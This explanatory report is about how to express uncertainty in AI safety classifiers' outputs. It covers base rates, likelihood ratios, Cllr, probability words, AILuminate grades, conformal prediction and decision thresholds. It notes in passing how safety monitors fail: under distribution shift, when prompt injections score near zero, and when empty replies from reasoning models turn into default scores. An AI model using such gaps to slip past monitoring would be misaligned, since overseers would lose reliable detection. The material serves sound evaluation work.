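A 95 percent confidence interval usually covers only sampling error, the chance differences between one sample and another. If reviewers read 288 flagged conversations and find 90 harmful, the interval for the detector's precision on similar conversations is about 26 to 37 percent.

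If the base rate then falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, precision drops to 4 percent. If the base rate stays the same but new users raise the false positive rate from 2 to 8 percent, precision drops to 10 percent (90 correct flags out of 882). Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger increase in the false positive rate when they moved one jailbreak detector from curated prompts to real ones. Both precision values lie far outside the interval, and a larger sample of the old conversations would only have narrowed it.

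Confidence intervals around scores are even more misleading. Suppose a guard model gives 400 conversations an average score of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.895 to 0.905, but it describes only how precisely the average score is known. If the model is uncalibrated and only 36 percent of those conversations are harmful, the average score overestimates the harmful share by 54 percentage points. Scoring four times as many conversations would halve the interval's width without reducing that error.

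Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. A confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty. Distribution shift and missing calibration fall under indirect uncertainty, which usually appears as a list of caveats. The trials of ranges tested direct uncertainty, so their results don't justify replacing a warning about distribution shift with a confidence interval.

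A company can express part of the indirect uncertainty as a range by calculating its result under several assumptions. If between 0.1 and 2 percent of conversations are harmful, between 4 and 48 percent of the example detector's flags are correct. This range has no probability attached to it, so it is not a confidence interval. It is only as good as the two base rates the company chose, so readers need to see them.

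### How forensic scientists convert scores

Forensic software has the same problem as a safety classifier. A program that compares two voice recordings produces a similarity score, and the score has no fixed meaning for a court. Many forensic scientists therefore convert it into a likelihood ratio, which for a flag is recall divided by the false positive rate. The conversion has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of recordings whose origin is known, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers, in conditions like those of the case.
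2. Run the program on every pair.
3. Fit a curve that turns each score into the odds that a pair comes from the same speaker. Logistic regression, the method behind Platt scaling, and isotonic regression are common choices.
4. Divide those odds by the odds of a same-speaker pair in the collection. The result is the likelihood ratio.
5. Test the likelihood ratios on other pairs of known origin.

Recalibration alone stops after the third step. The fourth step removes the base rate of the calibration data, which is unrelated to the case. A calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half of the calibration items were harmful, the likelihood ratio is 9. If only a tenth were harmful, it is 81, which is much stronger evidence.

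The conversion also works for ordinary machine-learning classifiers. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) applies it to a classifier that infers what a phone's owner was doing. A developer who has likelihood ratios doesn't need a new calibration for every use. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) explains that the right threshold follows directly from how serious each kind of error is. NIST, the US standards institute, required entrants in its 2012 speaker recognition evaluation to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions.

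Converting scores also preserves information that a flag discards. The example detector's flags have a likelihood ratio of 45, but this is an average over very different scores. The table splits the 288 flags from the earlier threshold example into three bands.

| Score | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 178 | 17 | 14% |
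| 0.8 to 0.95 | 30 | 19 | 156 | 61% |
| Above 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 2,970 | 97% |

Someone who hears only that the detector flagged a conversation would put the chance of harm at 31 percent, which is wrong for every band. But the last likelihood ratio is based on a single harmless conversation, so its true value could be several times lower.

### Cllr, the measure of accuracy

Forensic scientists test likelihood ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), a review found it in every study it covered on identifying writers by their style. With harmful and harmless items in place of matching and non-matching pairs, the formula is:

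Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over harmless items)

Each item adds a penalty, which is high when the likelihood ratio (LR) strongly supports the wrong conclusion. An LR of 45 adds a penalty of 0.03 if the item is harmful and 5.5 if it is harmless. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0, and a system that always gave an LR of 1, which is no evidence, would have a Cllr of 1. A value above 1 means the system is worse than one that provides no evidence.

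The example detector gives a likelihood ratio of 45 for a flag and about 0.1 for the absence of one. Its Cllr is 0.31. If the developer exaggerated the ratio for a flag a hundredfold, to 4,500, Cllr would rise to 0.36. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains how to split Cllr into two parts. In the exaggerated case, 0.31 reflects how well the system separates the two groups, and the remaining 0.05 is the penalty for bad calibration.

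That penalty is surprisingly small for such a large exaggeration. At a base rate of 1 percent, a likelihood ratio of 4,500 would make a 31 percent chance of harm look like 98 percent. The penalty is small because Cllr weights harmful and harmless items equally, as though half of all items were harmful, and only 2 percent of the harmless ones get a flag. A good Cllr is therefore only weak evidence that the likelihood ratios reported with flags for rare harms are accurate.

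The data used to estimate a likelihood ratio matter as much as the formula. Likelihood ratios don't vary with prevalence, which *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* counts as an advantage, but other kinds of distribution shift can change them. The detector's ratio would fall from 45 to 11 if its false positive rate rose from 2 to 8 percent.

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argued that an expert's likelihood ratio cannot be handed to a separate decision maker, because Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and not the transfer of information to someone else. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reject this criticism in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. In practice, a safety team's likelihood ratio of 45 depends on the team's choice of test data, and a reader who would have chosen differently has no reason to adopt it unchanged.

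### Whether lay people understand likelihood ratios

Experts mostly agree that the likelihood ratio is the logically correct way to express the strength of evidence, and bodies such as the Royal Statistical Society endorse it, but lay readers rarely use it as intended. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers on the question in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* Many of the experiments asked people how likely a suspect was to be guilty before and after they read the forensic evidence. Dividing the odds after by the odds before gives the likelihood ratio the person in effect used. For example, someone whose odds of guilt rise from 1:4 to 1:1 has used a likelihood ratio of 4.

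People gave the evidence far too little weight in nearly every study. A stated likelihood ratio of 1 million often had a median effect of less than 10. In one experiment with a stated ratio of 100, the median effect was also below 10, whether people saw the number, the equivalent chance of a random match or a verbal description.

Some of this shortfall may be reasonable. Several experiments asked about guilt, which depends on more than whether a fingerprint matches, and a reader may suspect that laboratories make errors more often than one time in a million. It is harder to justify discounting a ratio of 100 on these grounds.

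Readers may also fail to distinguish a likelihood ratio near the detector's 45 from a much smaller one. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, gave people likelihood ratios of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 or 550,000. Average beliefs were about the same for 5 and 55, and about the same for the three higher values. From this and similar results, Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort likelihood ratios into two groups, with a border somewhere between 100 and 450. At a base rate of 1 percent, a reader who treated 45 like 5 would put the chance of harm at 5 percent instead of 31 percent.

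Others make the opposite mistake and read the likelihood ratio as the odds of harm, which turns a ratio of 45 into a 98 percent chance. Explaining the ratio doesn't help much with either error. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of an expert witness who either did or didn't explain what the number meant. The figures here leave out people who began with even odds, because for them the right answer and this mistake look identical. Of the rest, 3 percent of those who heard the explanation and 0.7 percent of those who didn't updated their beliefs correctly, while 13 and 17 percent, respectively, mistook the ratio for the odds.

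*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments, with 494 and 411 people, in which evidence weakly supporting guilt tended to reduce people's belief in guilt. This is probably because readers expect a prosecution expert to present the best evidence available, so they take weak support as a sign that nothing better exists. The effect was strongest when the evidence was described in words. In a later experiment by Martire and others, 64 percent of people showed the effect with a verbal statement and 13 percent with a number, according to Morrison and colleagues.

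A flag from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds of harm fourfold. A minister who reads that the flag gives "weak support" for harm may still have the same reaction and conclude that the conversation is probably fine.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed giving people test results instead. Participants read, for example, that examiners had correctly matched 99 of 100 pairs of fingerprints from the same person and wrongly matched 1 of 100 pairs from different people. The 738 participants responded more to differences in the strength of the evidence with this format than with likelihood ratios. A second group of 499 people got both formats and tended to ignore the likelihood ratio.

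However, the two formats covered different ranges of evidence. The test results ranged from 50 percent correct, which is no evidence, to 99 percent correct, a likelihood ratio of 99, while the stated likelihood ratios started at 5. Someone who began with even odds should have ended between 50 and 99 percent with the first format and between 83 and almost 100 percent with the second, so some of the difference in responses was justified. The test-result format also has the same flaw as the "90 of 100 and 2 of 100" version above, because it implies that half of all cases are true matches.

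Format may matter less in longer documents. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a study in which Bali and Martire gave lay people an entire expert report and found no significant effect of how it expressed the conclusion.

### The same flag in five formats

Suppose the example detector flags a conversation with a score of 0.7. A report could describe the result in any of these ways:

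| Wording | What a reader learns | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| "The conversation scored 0.7." | The score is above the threshold of 0.5, if the report gives the threshold | How often conversations with such scores are harmful (about 14 percent here) |
| "31 percent of flags are right." | The chance that a flag is right | The base rate behind the figure, the misses, and the difference between high and low scores |
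| "Of 288 flagged conversations, 90 are harmful." | The same chance, what it is a percentage of, and the number of wrong flags | The misses, and whether anyone counted the 90 or calculated it from an assumed base rate |
| "A flag is 45 times as probable for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one." | The strength of the evidence, for use with any base rate | The chance of harm |
| "Between 4 and 48 percent of flags are right, if between 0.1 and 2 percent of conversations are harmful." | How strongly the answer depends on the base rate | Which base rate is more likely, and errors in the detector's recall and false positive rate |

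The likelihood ratio is the most useful format for an analyst who knows the local base rate, but the evidence for giving it alone to other readers is poor. Natural frequencies have the best support for those readers. A writer who is unsure of the base rate can give counts for two possible rates: "If 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, 9 of 209 flags are right. If 200 are harmful, 180 of 376 flags are right." None of the experiments above tested giving two sets of counts, but this format states the assumed base rates and requires no arithmetic from the reader.

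### When no calibration data exist

Without labelled data, a company can use only the first wording in the table, and it needs to be accompanied by different information. The company can report the score's rank, for instance that the conversation scored higher than 98 percent of last month's conversations. This requires no labels and doesn't encourage readers to mistake 0.7 for a 70 percent chance, but it doesn't show how many of the top 2 percent are harmful.

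A ceiling on precision is sometimes possible. The number of right flags can't exceed the number of harmful conversations, so:

precision ≤ base rate / flagged share

If a detector flags 288 of 10,000 conversations and there is good reason to think that no more than 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, at most 35 percent of the flags are right, however good the detector is. The share could be as low as zero, because every flag could be wrong.

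Even a small labelled sample is useful. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find 16 harmful, the confidence interval for precision is about 21 to 46 percent. This is wide, but it excludes the 70 percent that a reader might infer from the score. To estimate recall, reviewers would also need to read conversations that the detector didn't flag.

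## Formats that replace the number

A company that can't support a probability can instead report a word such as "likely", a risk category or a grade. It can also rate the quality of its evidence or decline to classify the item. These formats keep readers from mistaking a score of 0.7 for a 70 percent chance. Most of them are still based on a number, though, so somebody has to decide which numbers get which label.

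### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability above 66 percent, "very likely" above 90 percent, "unlikely" below 33 percent, and "very unlikely" below 10 percent.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested whether the public understands the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They showed eight sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probability the writers meant. In every country's sample, answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. One group could open a table of definitions but did so only about one time in eight, and on average 27 percent of their answers were consistent with the IPCC's definitions. The other group saw the range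 next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and on average 40 percent of their answers were consistent.

Forty percent is low for readers who had the definition in front of them. One reason is that the outer ranges are narrow, so a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85 percent counts as wrong. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, argues that the IPCC put its boundaries in the wrong places. Ranges based on how Americans use these words matched about 40 percent of answers from Australian and British readers, while the IPCC's ranges matched 26 percent. Budescu also recommends printing a range beside the word every time it appears.

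*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that supports that advice. In it, 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, read sentences from US intelligence reports containing terms such as "very unlikely". Some readers saw the official range for the term in brackets, some could open a table of ranges or hover over the term, and some saw only the term. The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20 percent, shares 10 points of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 66 percent with brackets and 32 percent with the term alone. The table and the hover text helped little.

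Readers who learn one organisation's terms can still misread another's. The table draws on ODNI's *ICD 203* (the US directive on analytic standards), the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

| Organisation | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | 80–95% |
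| UK intelligence agencies | 55–75% | 80–90% |
| NATO | 60–90% | More than 90% |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% |

American analysts call an event with a probability of 85 percent "very likely", while the IPCC, EFSA and NATO call it only "likely". Writers and readers can differ even within one government. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90 percent, while policy readers most often took it to mean 80 percent.

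All these scales assume the writer has a probability to translate. When 1 percent of conversations are harmful, 31 percent of the example detector's flags are right, so an American analyst would have to call a flagged conversation "unlikely" to be harmful. When 0.1 percent are harmful, the analyst would have to write "almost no chance". A developer who treated the conversation's score of 0.9 as a probability would write "very likely harmful".

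The IPCC's probability terms, such as "likely", may have a similar weakness. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that they express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to a method that produces normalised scores. Dethier says they express neither long-run frequencies nor degrees of belief, because the IPCC calculates them with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. An uncalibrated classifier also produces normalised scores, and a probability word would hide that from the reader.

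### Risk categories

Whether a probability is "high" depends on the event. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 avalanches per 100 slopes. They may have chosen low figures because a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche is very high for someone about to cross the slope. A safety team could similarly call a conversation "high risk" if it has a 31 percent chance of being harmful. That is 31 times the average when 1 percent of conversations are harmful, but the conversation is still probably harmless.

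Courts face this ambiguity when they use tools that rate defendants as low, medium or high risk. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, compared ratings from one such tool, COMPAS, with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and counted medium and high ratings as predictions of a new offence. Within two years, police arrested 61 percent of the people rated medium or high risk for crime in general. Only 20 percent of those rated medium or high risk for violent crime were later arrested for one. A judge who took such a violence rating to mean that a defendant would probably commit a violent crime would have been wrong about four people in five, judging by arrests.

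Categories can also leave out the period they cover. The British government's risk register scores the likelihood of disasters and attacks from 1 to 5. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts. A 10 percent risk over two years becomes 23 percent over five if the yearly risk stays constant, so readers need to know the period to compare the likelihood of an accident with that of an attack. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines "severe" as "an attack is highly likely" and gives no period.

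*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a misinformation detector that gives a text a risk index from 0 to 100 and translates it into one of six verdicts. Texts at 80 or above are "very likely misinformation with high viral spread potential", and two middle bands are "uncertain". The researchers based the bands on calibration curves from a test set of 153 texts, an average of about 25 per band. They then checked the bands on the same texts, so the check can't show how well the verdicts would hold for new ones.

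The accuracy of the verdicts also depends on the base rate. About 52 percent of the texts in the full collection were misinformation. If the index were a calibrated probability for that collection, a text scoring 80 would have an 80 percent chance of being misinformation. On a website where 1 percent of texts were misinformation and nothing else differed, the chance would be about 4 percent, but the verdict would still be "very likely".

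FakeSpotter adds a caution index, the average of three measures: how much the ratings vary over three runs, how ironic the text seems, and how much two risk estimates differ. A high value is a good reason to check a verdict, but a low value is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because the same language model supplies all the ratings and can make the same mistake in all three runs.

### Grades from an automated evaluator

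AILuminate, published by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, grades whole AI systems to guide developers and inform purchasers and policymakers. The current safety benchmark, version 1.0, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. A separate jailbreak benchmark is still a draft, and its report doesn't name the models it tested.

MLCommons arrives at a grade in four steps:

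1. It sends the system 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard.
2. A group of evaluator models classifies each response as violating the benchmark's policy or not. MLCommons keeps the exact combination secret so that developers can't use it as a filter to pass the test.
3. MLCommons divides the system's share of violating responses by that of a reference system. The reference comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and takes the worse score of the two.
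4. It converts the ratio into a grade.

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference system. If 2 percent of the reference system's responses violate the policy, a system with a 0.9 percent violation rate is graded "Very Good". If a better reference system with a 1 percent rate later replaces the first, the same system's grade becomes "Good", even though its behavior hasn't changed. MLCommons warns that a good grade means the system's risk is no higher than the reference system's within the tested scope, not that the system is risk-free.

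Evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty MLCommons has observed. MLCommons designed its evaluators to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. It argues that this bias largely cancels out because the reference system's score has the same bias. But equal error rates cancel out when one system's score is subtracted from another's, and AILuminate uses ratios instead. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical evaluator with 95 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate.

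| System | True share of violations | Correct grade | Share the evaluator reports | Grade awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 2.0% | Good | 3.9% | Good |
| Safer system | 0.5% | Very Good (ratio 0.25) | 2.5% | Good (ratio 0.64) |
| Riskier system | 6.5% | Poor (ratio 3.25) | 8.0% | Fair (ratio 2.08) |

Wrong flags move every ratio closer to 1, which makes good and bad systems look more alike. If the evaluator wrongly flags more than 0.1 percent of acceptable responses, even a system that never violates the policy can't be expected to earn the top grade, "Excellent".

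MLCommons calculates an error band for each result and acknowledges that a band can span several grades, but the grade is a single word. Chance in the choice of prompts adds to the uncertainty. A system with 12 violations in 12,000 responses (0.1 percent) is at the limit for "Excellent", and even with a perfect evaluator its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.17 percent.

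The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system violates the policy on 110 of the 1,000 self-harm prompts and on no others. Its overall share is 0.9 percent, which is "Very Good" against a reference of 2 percent. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a buyer who reads the detailed report would find the problem.

A model's grade can change with the language and configuration tested, so a buyer needs to know both. Among 2024 models in the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Google's Gemma 2 9b was "Very Good" and Mistral Large with a filter on its output was "Good". In the French results, the two grades were reversed. Without the filter, Mistral Large was only "Fair" in English.

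Three systems on the French page, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, have no grades because their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. If providers with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published grades will make the market look safer than it is. The page also warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", which means they can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a system is safe. The prompts are artificial, each test is a single exchange, and the tests don't cover expert attackers.

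### Ratings of the evidence

Another approach keeps the figure and adds a judgment about its quality. In medicine, many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for likely bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. A treatment can therefore have a large estimated benefit and a low rating.

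A company could rate a classifier's figures on similar grounds. A precision measured on last month's conversations in the same product should get a higher rating than one measured on curated prompts, because curated prompts are indirect evidence about real users. The company would also have to explain the rating. The US directive requires analysts to note the causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and to explain how they affect the judgment. The UK government has a scale for analytical confidence separate from its probability terms.

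Even specialists can confuse the IPCC's likelihood scale with its separate scale for confidence in findings. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as roughly equivalent to "more likely than not", although "medium confidence" describes the evidence and "more likely than not" is a probability.

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, August 2026) tested what non-experts do with such a rating. In the experiment, 296 American adults played the operator of an electric circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. Each person saw wind speed forecasts and decided whether to cut the power before the wind could exceed 50 miles per hour. Only some forecasts came with a line stating that forecasters had high or low confidence in them.

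People earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents for each shutdown, and lost 10 cents if they left the power on and the wind exceeded the limit. At these payoffs, shutting down was the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35 percent. The low-confidence line made people more likely to shut down when the chance was 25 percent and less likely to when it was 50 or 75 percent, which was toward the worse choice in all three cases. The high-confidence line made little difference except at 95 percent, where it increased shutdowns.

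The stated confidence did not affect the outcomes, which followed the stated chances. Participants couldn't know that, and it would be sensible to adjust somewhat for a doubtful forecast. But someone who lowered a 75 percent chance partway toward 50 percent should still have cut the power. Fygenson and colleagues conclude that low confidence made people less sure about the action the forecast called for.

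A second experiment added icons to the text, and a third changed the look of the forecast itself. Several of the designs had similar effects. People also associated the colors of the red, yellow and green icons with danger, so a red "low confidence" mark beside a classifier's figure could look like a warning about the conversation. The participants were members of the public with modest skill at reading graphs, so the size of the effects may differ for officials. The direction of the effects still supports stating what a low rating implies, for example that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

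### Declining to answer

A classifier can also have an "inconclusive" band between two thresholds. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, a developer could clear those scoring up to 0.3, flag those above 0.8 and send the rest to reviewers.

| Result | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Inconclusive | 38 | 970 | 4% |
| Cleared | 2 | 8,910 | 0.02% |

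The classifier correctly labels 99.8 percent of the conversations it decides. That figure leaves out 38 of the 100 harmful conversations, so a company that reports accuracy on decided items should also report how many the classifier left undecided. The band helps only with uncertain scores, so it misses attacks that score close to zero, as many of the prompt injections in Biswas's tests did.

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the band so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. For each item it produces a set of possible labels, here "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. Suppose a developer wants the correct label to be in the set at least 90 percent of the time:

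1. Take 99 labelled conversations that played no part in training the classifier.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A harmful conversation that scored 0.7 gets 0.3. The higher the result, the worse the classifier did.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the limit. Suppose it is 0.6. In general, the position is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, for n conversations.
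4. For a new conversation, make the same calculation for each label, and include every label whose result doesn't exceed the limit. A score of 0.9 gives 0.1 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless", so the set contains only "harmful". A score of 0.5 gives 0.5 for both, so the set contains both.
5. Report a label if it is the only one in the set. Otherwise, report that the result is inconclusive.

With this limit, scores from 0.4 to 0.6 are inconclusive. The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, because the method uses only their order. It requires the 99 conversations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from the same traffic. The new conversation's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

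The guarantee covers all conversations together. If only 1 percent are harmful, the method could label every harmful conversation "harmless" and still be right 99 percent of the time. A developer can prevent this by calculating separate limits from harmful and harmless examples. Even then, in a set of 10,000 conversations, a 90 percent guarantee would allow 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones to get the single label "harmful", alongside at most 100 harmful ones. "90 percent coverage" therefore doesn't mean that 90 percent of the conversations labelled "harmful" are harmful. Reading it that way is the same mistake as confusing recall with precision.

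The guarantee also lapses when the data change. Leong tried to restore it by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new data, but for three of four classifiers the weighting stopped working without warning.

Software has to distinguish an inconclusive result from a missing one. Leong asked reasoning models to score a text within a limit of 16 tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. A monitor that turns an empty reply into a default score would report a result where none exists. Leong recommends treating such replies as failures.

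### The value judgment in a category

The main objection to categories is that whoever sets the boundary makes a value judgment that readers can't see. If a developer labels conversations scoring above 0.8 "high risk", 75 percent of the labeled conversations are harmful, but 40 percent of all harmful conversations go unlabeled. If the boundary is 0.5, only 31 percent of the labeled conversations are harmful, but only 10 percent of all harmful conversations go unlabeled. The choice between these boundaries depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, but readers see the same "high risk" label either way.

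Climate reports show that the choice of verbal categories has consequences. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* points out that courts can decide on what is "more likely than not", while the IPCC has made little use of that category since its fourth assessment report. A finding with a probability of 60 percent could meet a court's standard, and American intelligence analysts would call it "likely", but it would not qualify as "likely" in an IPCC report. Vagueness can also suit the writer, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that people's preference for words over numbers may be strategic.

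Defenders of categories can argue that an uncalibrated score hides value judgments more than a category does. A score of 0.86 also depends on such judgments, including what the policy forbids and which examples the developers chose for training, but its two decimal places make it look like a measurement. For a classifier with no calibration data, "flagged, accuracy on this traffic unknown" describes the result more accurately than "86 percent".

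This reply is convincing only if the category isn't based on the false number. A "high risk" label for any score above 0.8 has every fault of the score and adds a cutoff that the reader can't see. The reply is also weak when a company knows how often items in a category turn out to be harmful, since it can then publish that figure, as in "High risk (score above 0.8): 60 of 80 such conversations were harmful." A reader who would have chosen a different cutoff can still use the count, and the experiments with probability words suggest putting the count right next to the label.

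## What a decision maker needs to be told

When a detector flags a conversation, the decision maker has to decide whether to act. The right choice depends on how likely the conversation is to be harmful, and on how bad it would be to act on a harmless conversation or ignore a harmful one. A company can measure the likelihood of harm, but how bad each mistake would be depends on what people value.

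### When a flag justifies action

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, which means acting on a harmless conversation, and C_FN is the cost of a miss, which means leaving a harmful one alone. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice if

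p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag justifies action when its chance of being right is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The example detector's flags meet that threshold when 1 conversation in 100 is harmful, because 31 percent of them are right, but not when 1 in 1,000 is harmful, because only 4.3 percent are right. Adding up the harm from misses and false alarms over 100,000 conversations gives the same answer.

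| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Cost of acting on every flag | Cost of ignoring every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,800 |

At the lower base rate, the company could still act on scores above 0.8, because about 23 percent of those flags would be right.

The rule works only if p is a real probability. Of the conversations that score between 0.5 and 0.8, 14 percent are harmful at a base rate of 1 in 100 and 1.6 percent at 1 in 1,000. Someone who put a score of 0.7 into the formula would act in both cases. That would be right at 1 in 100, even though the score is five times too high, but wrong at 1 in 1,000. A badly calibrated score leads to the wrong decision only when the cut-off lies between the score and the true probability, and nobody can tell whether it does without a rough idea of the true probability.

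Each possible action has its own cut-off, because a false alarm does more harm when the action is more drastic. The harm ratios in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | 100 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Hide the message | 20 | 5% | Act | Don't act |
| Close the account | 1 | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |

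### Who should choose the costs

The cost rule expresses the value judgment in a threshold as the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. At a base rate of 1 in 100, raising the example detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 178 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and adds 30 misses, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who ships the detector with a threshold of 0.8 therefore makes this judgment for every customer. The implied judgment also changes with the base rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same change removes about 180 false alarms and adds 3 misses, so it is an improvement unless a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

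Developers know best how the detector errs, but its errors mostly harm other people, namely the victims of missed threats and people whose accounts the company wrongly closes. Somebody who answers to both groups should choose the ratio. In a company, that is a senior executive. When a law permits or requires the scanning, it is the legislature. The law may also forbid an action regardless of the ratio, for instance by requiring individual evidence before a punishment.

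Few people can say offhand how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. A technical team can make the question easier by calculating how high that ratio must be for acting on a flag to be worthwhile. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful are 45 to 99, so acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in 1,000, a miss has to be more than 22 times as bad. An executive may well be confident that a missed suicide threat is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary message offering help, even without being able to put a number on either.

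The same approach works when the base rate is uncertain. With a likelihood ratio of 45 and a cost ratio of 20, the two choices are equally good when the prior odds against harm are 45 × 20 = 900 to 1. The decision maker then only needs to know whether more than about 1 in 900 conversations are harmful.

### Decisions that need no probability

For some decisions, a score only has to rank items well. If reviewers can read 300 conversations a day, they can start with the 300 highest scores, even if every score is ten times too high. This works best when the conversations are of a similar kind. If the same score means a higher risk in English than in Bangla, reviewers will read too many Bangla conversations and too few English ones. Reviewers also need to consider severity, because an unlikely bomb threat may deserve attention before a probable insult. The ranking also doesn't show whether reading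 300 conversations a day is enough.

An uncalibrated score can also show a trend, as long as the detector, the threshold and the kind of traffic stay the same. Under those conditions, a rise in the flagged share means that harm has become more common, provided that recall exceeds the false positive rate. But the size of the rise doesn't show how much harm has increased. When the true share of harmful conversations doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the example detector's flagged share rises only from 2.9 to 3.8 percent. A rise in the false positive rate from 2 to 2.9 percent would produce the same 3.8 percent without any additional harm, so a company that relies on the trend should periodically have people label a small random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

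### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Executives and regulators also decide whether a company should release an entire AI system. The developer may support the release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure confidence in such an argument and how to explain that confidence to executives. Its example is a published template for arguing that a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

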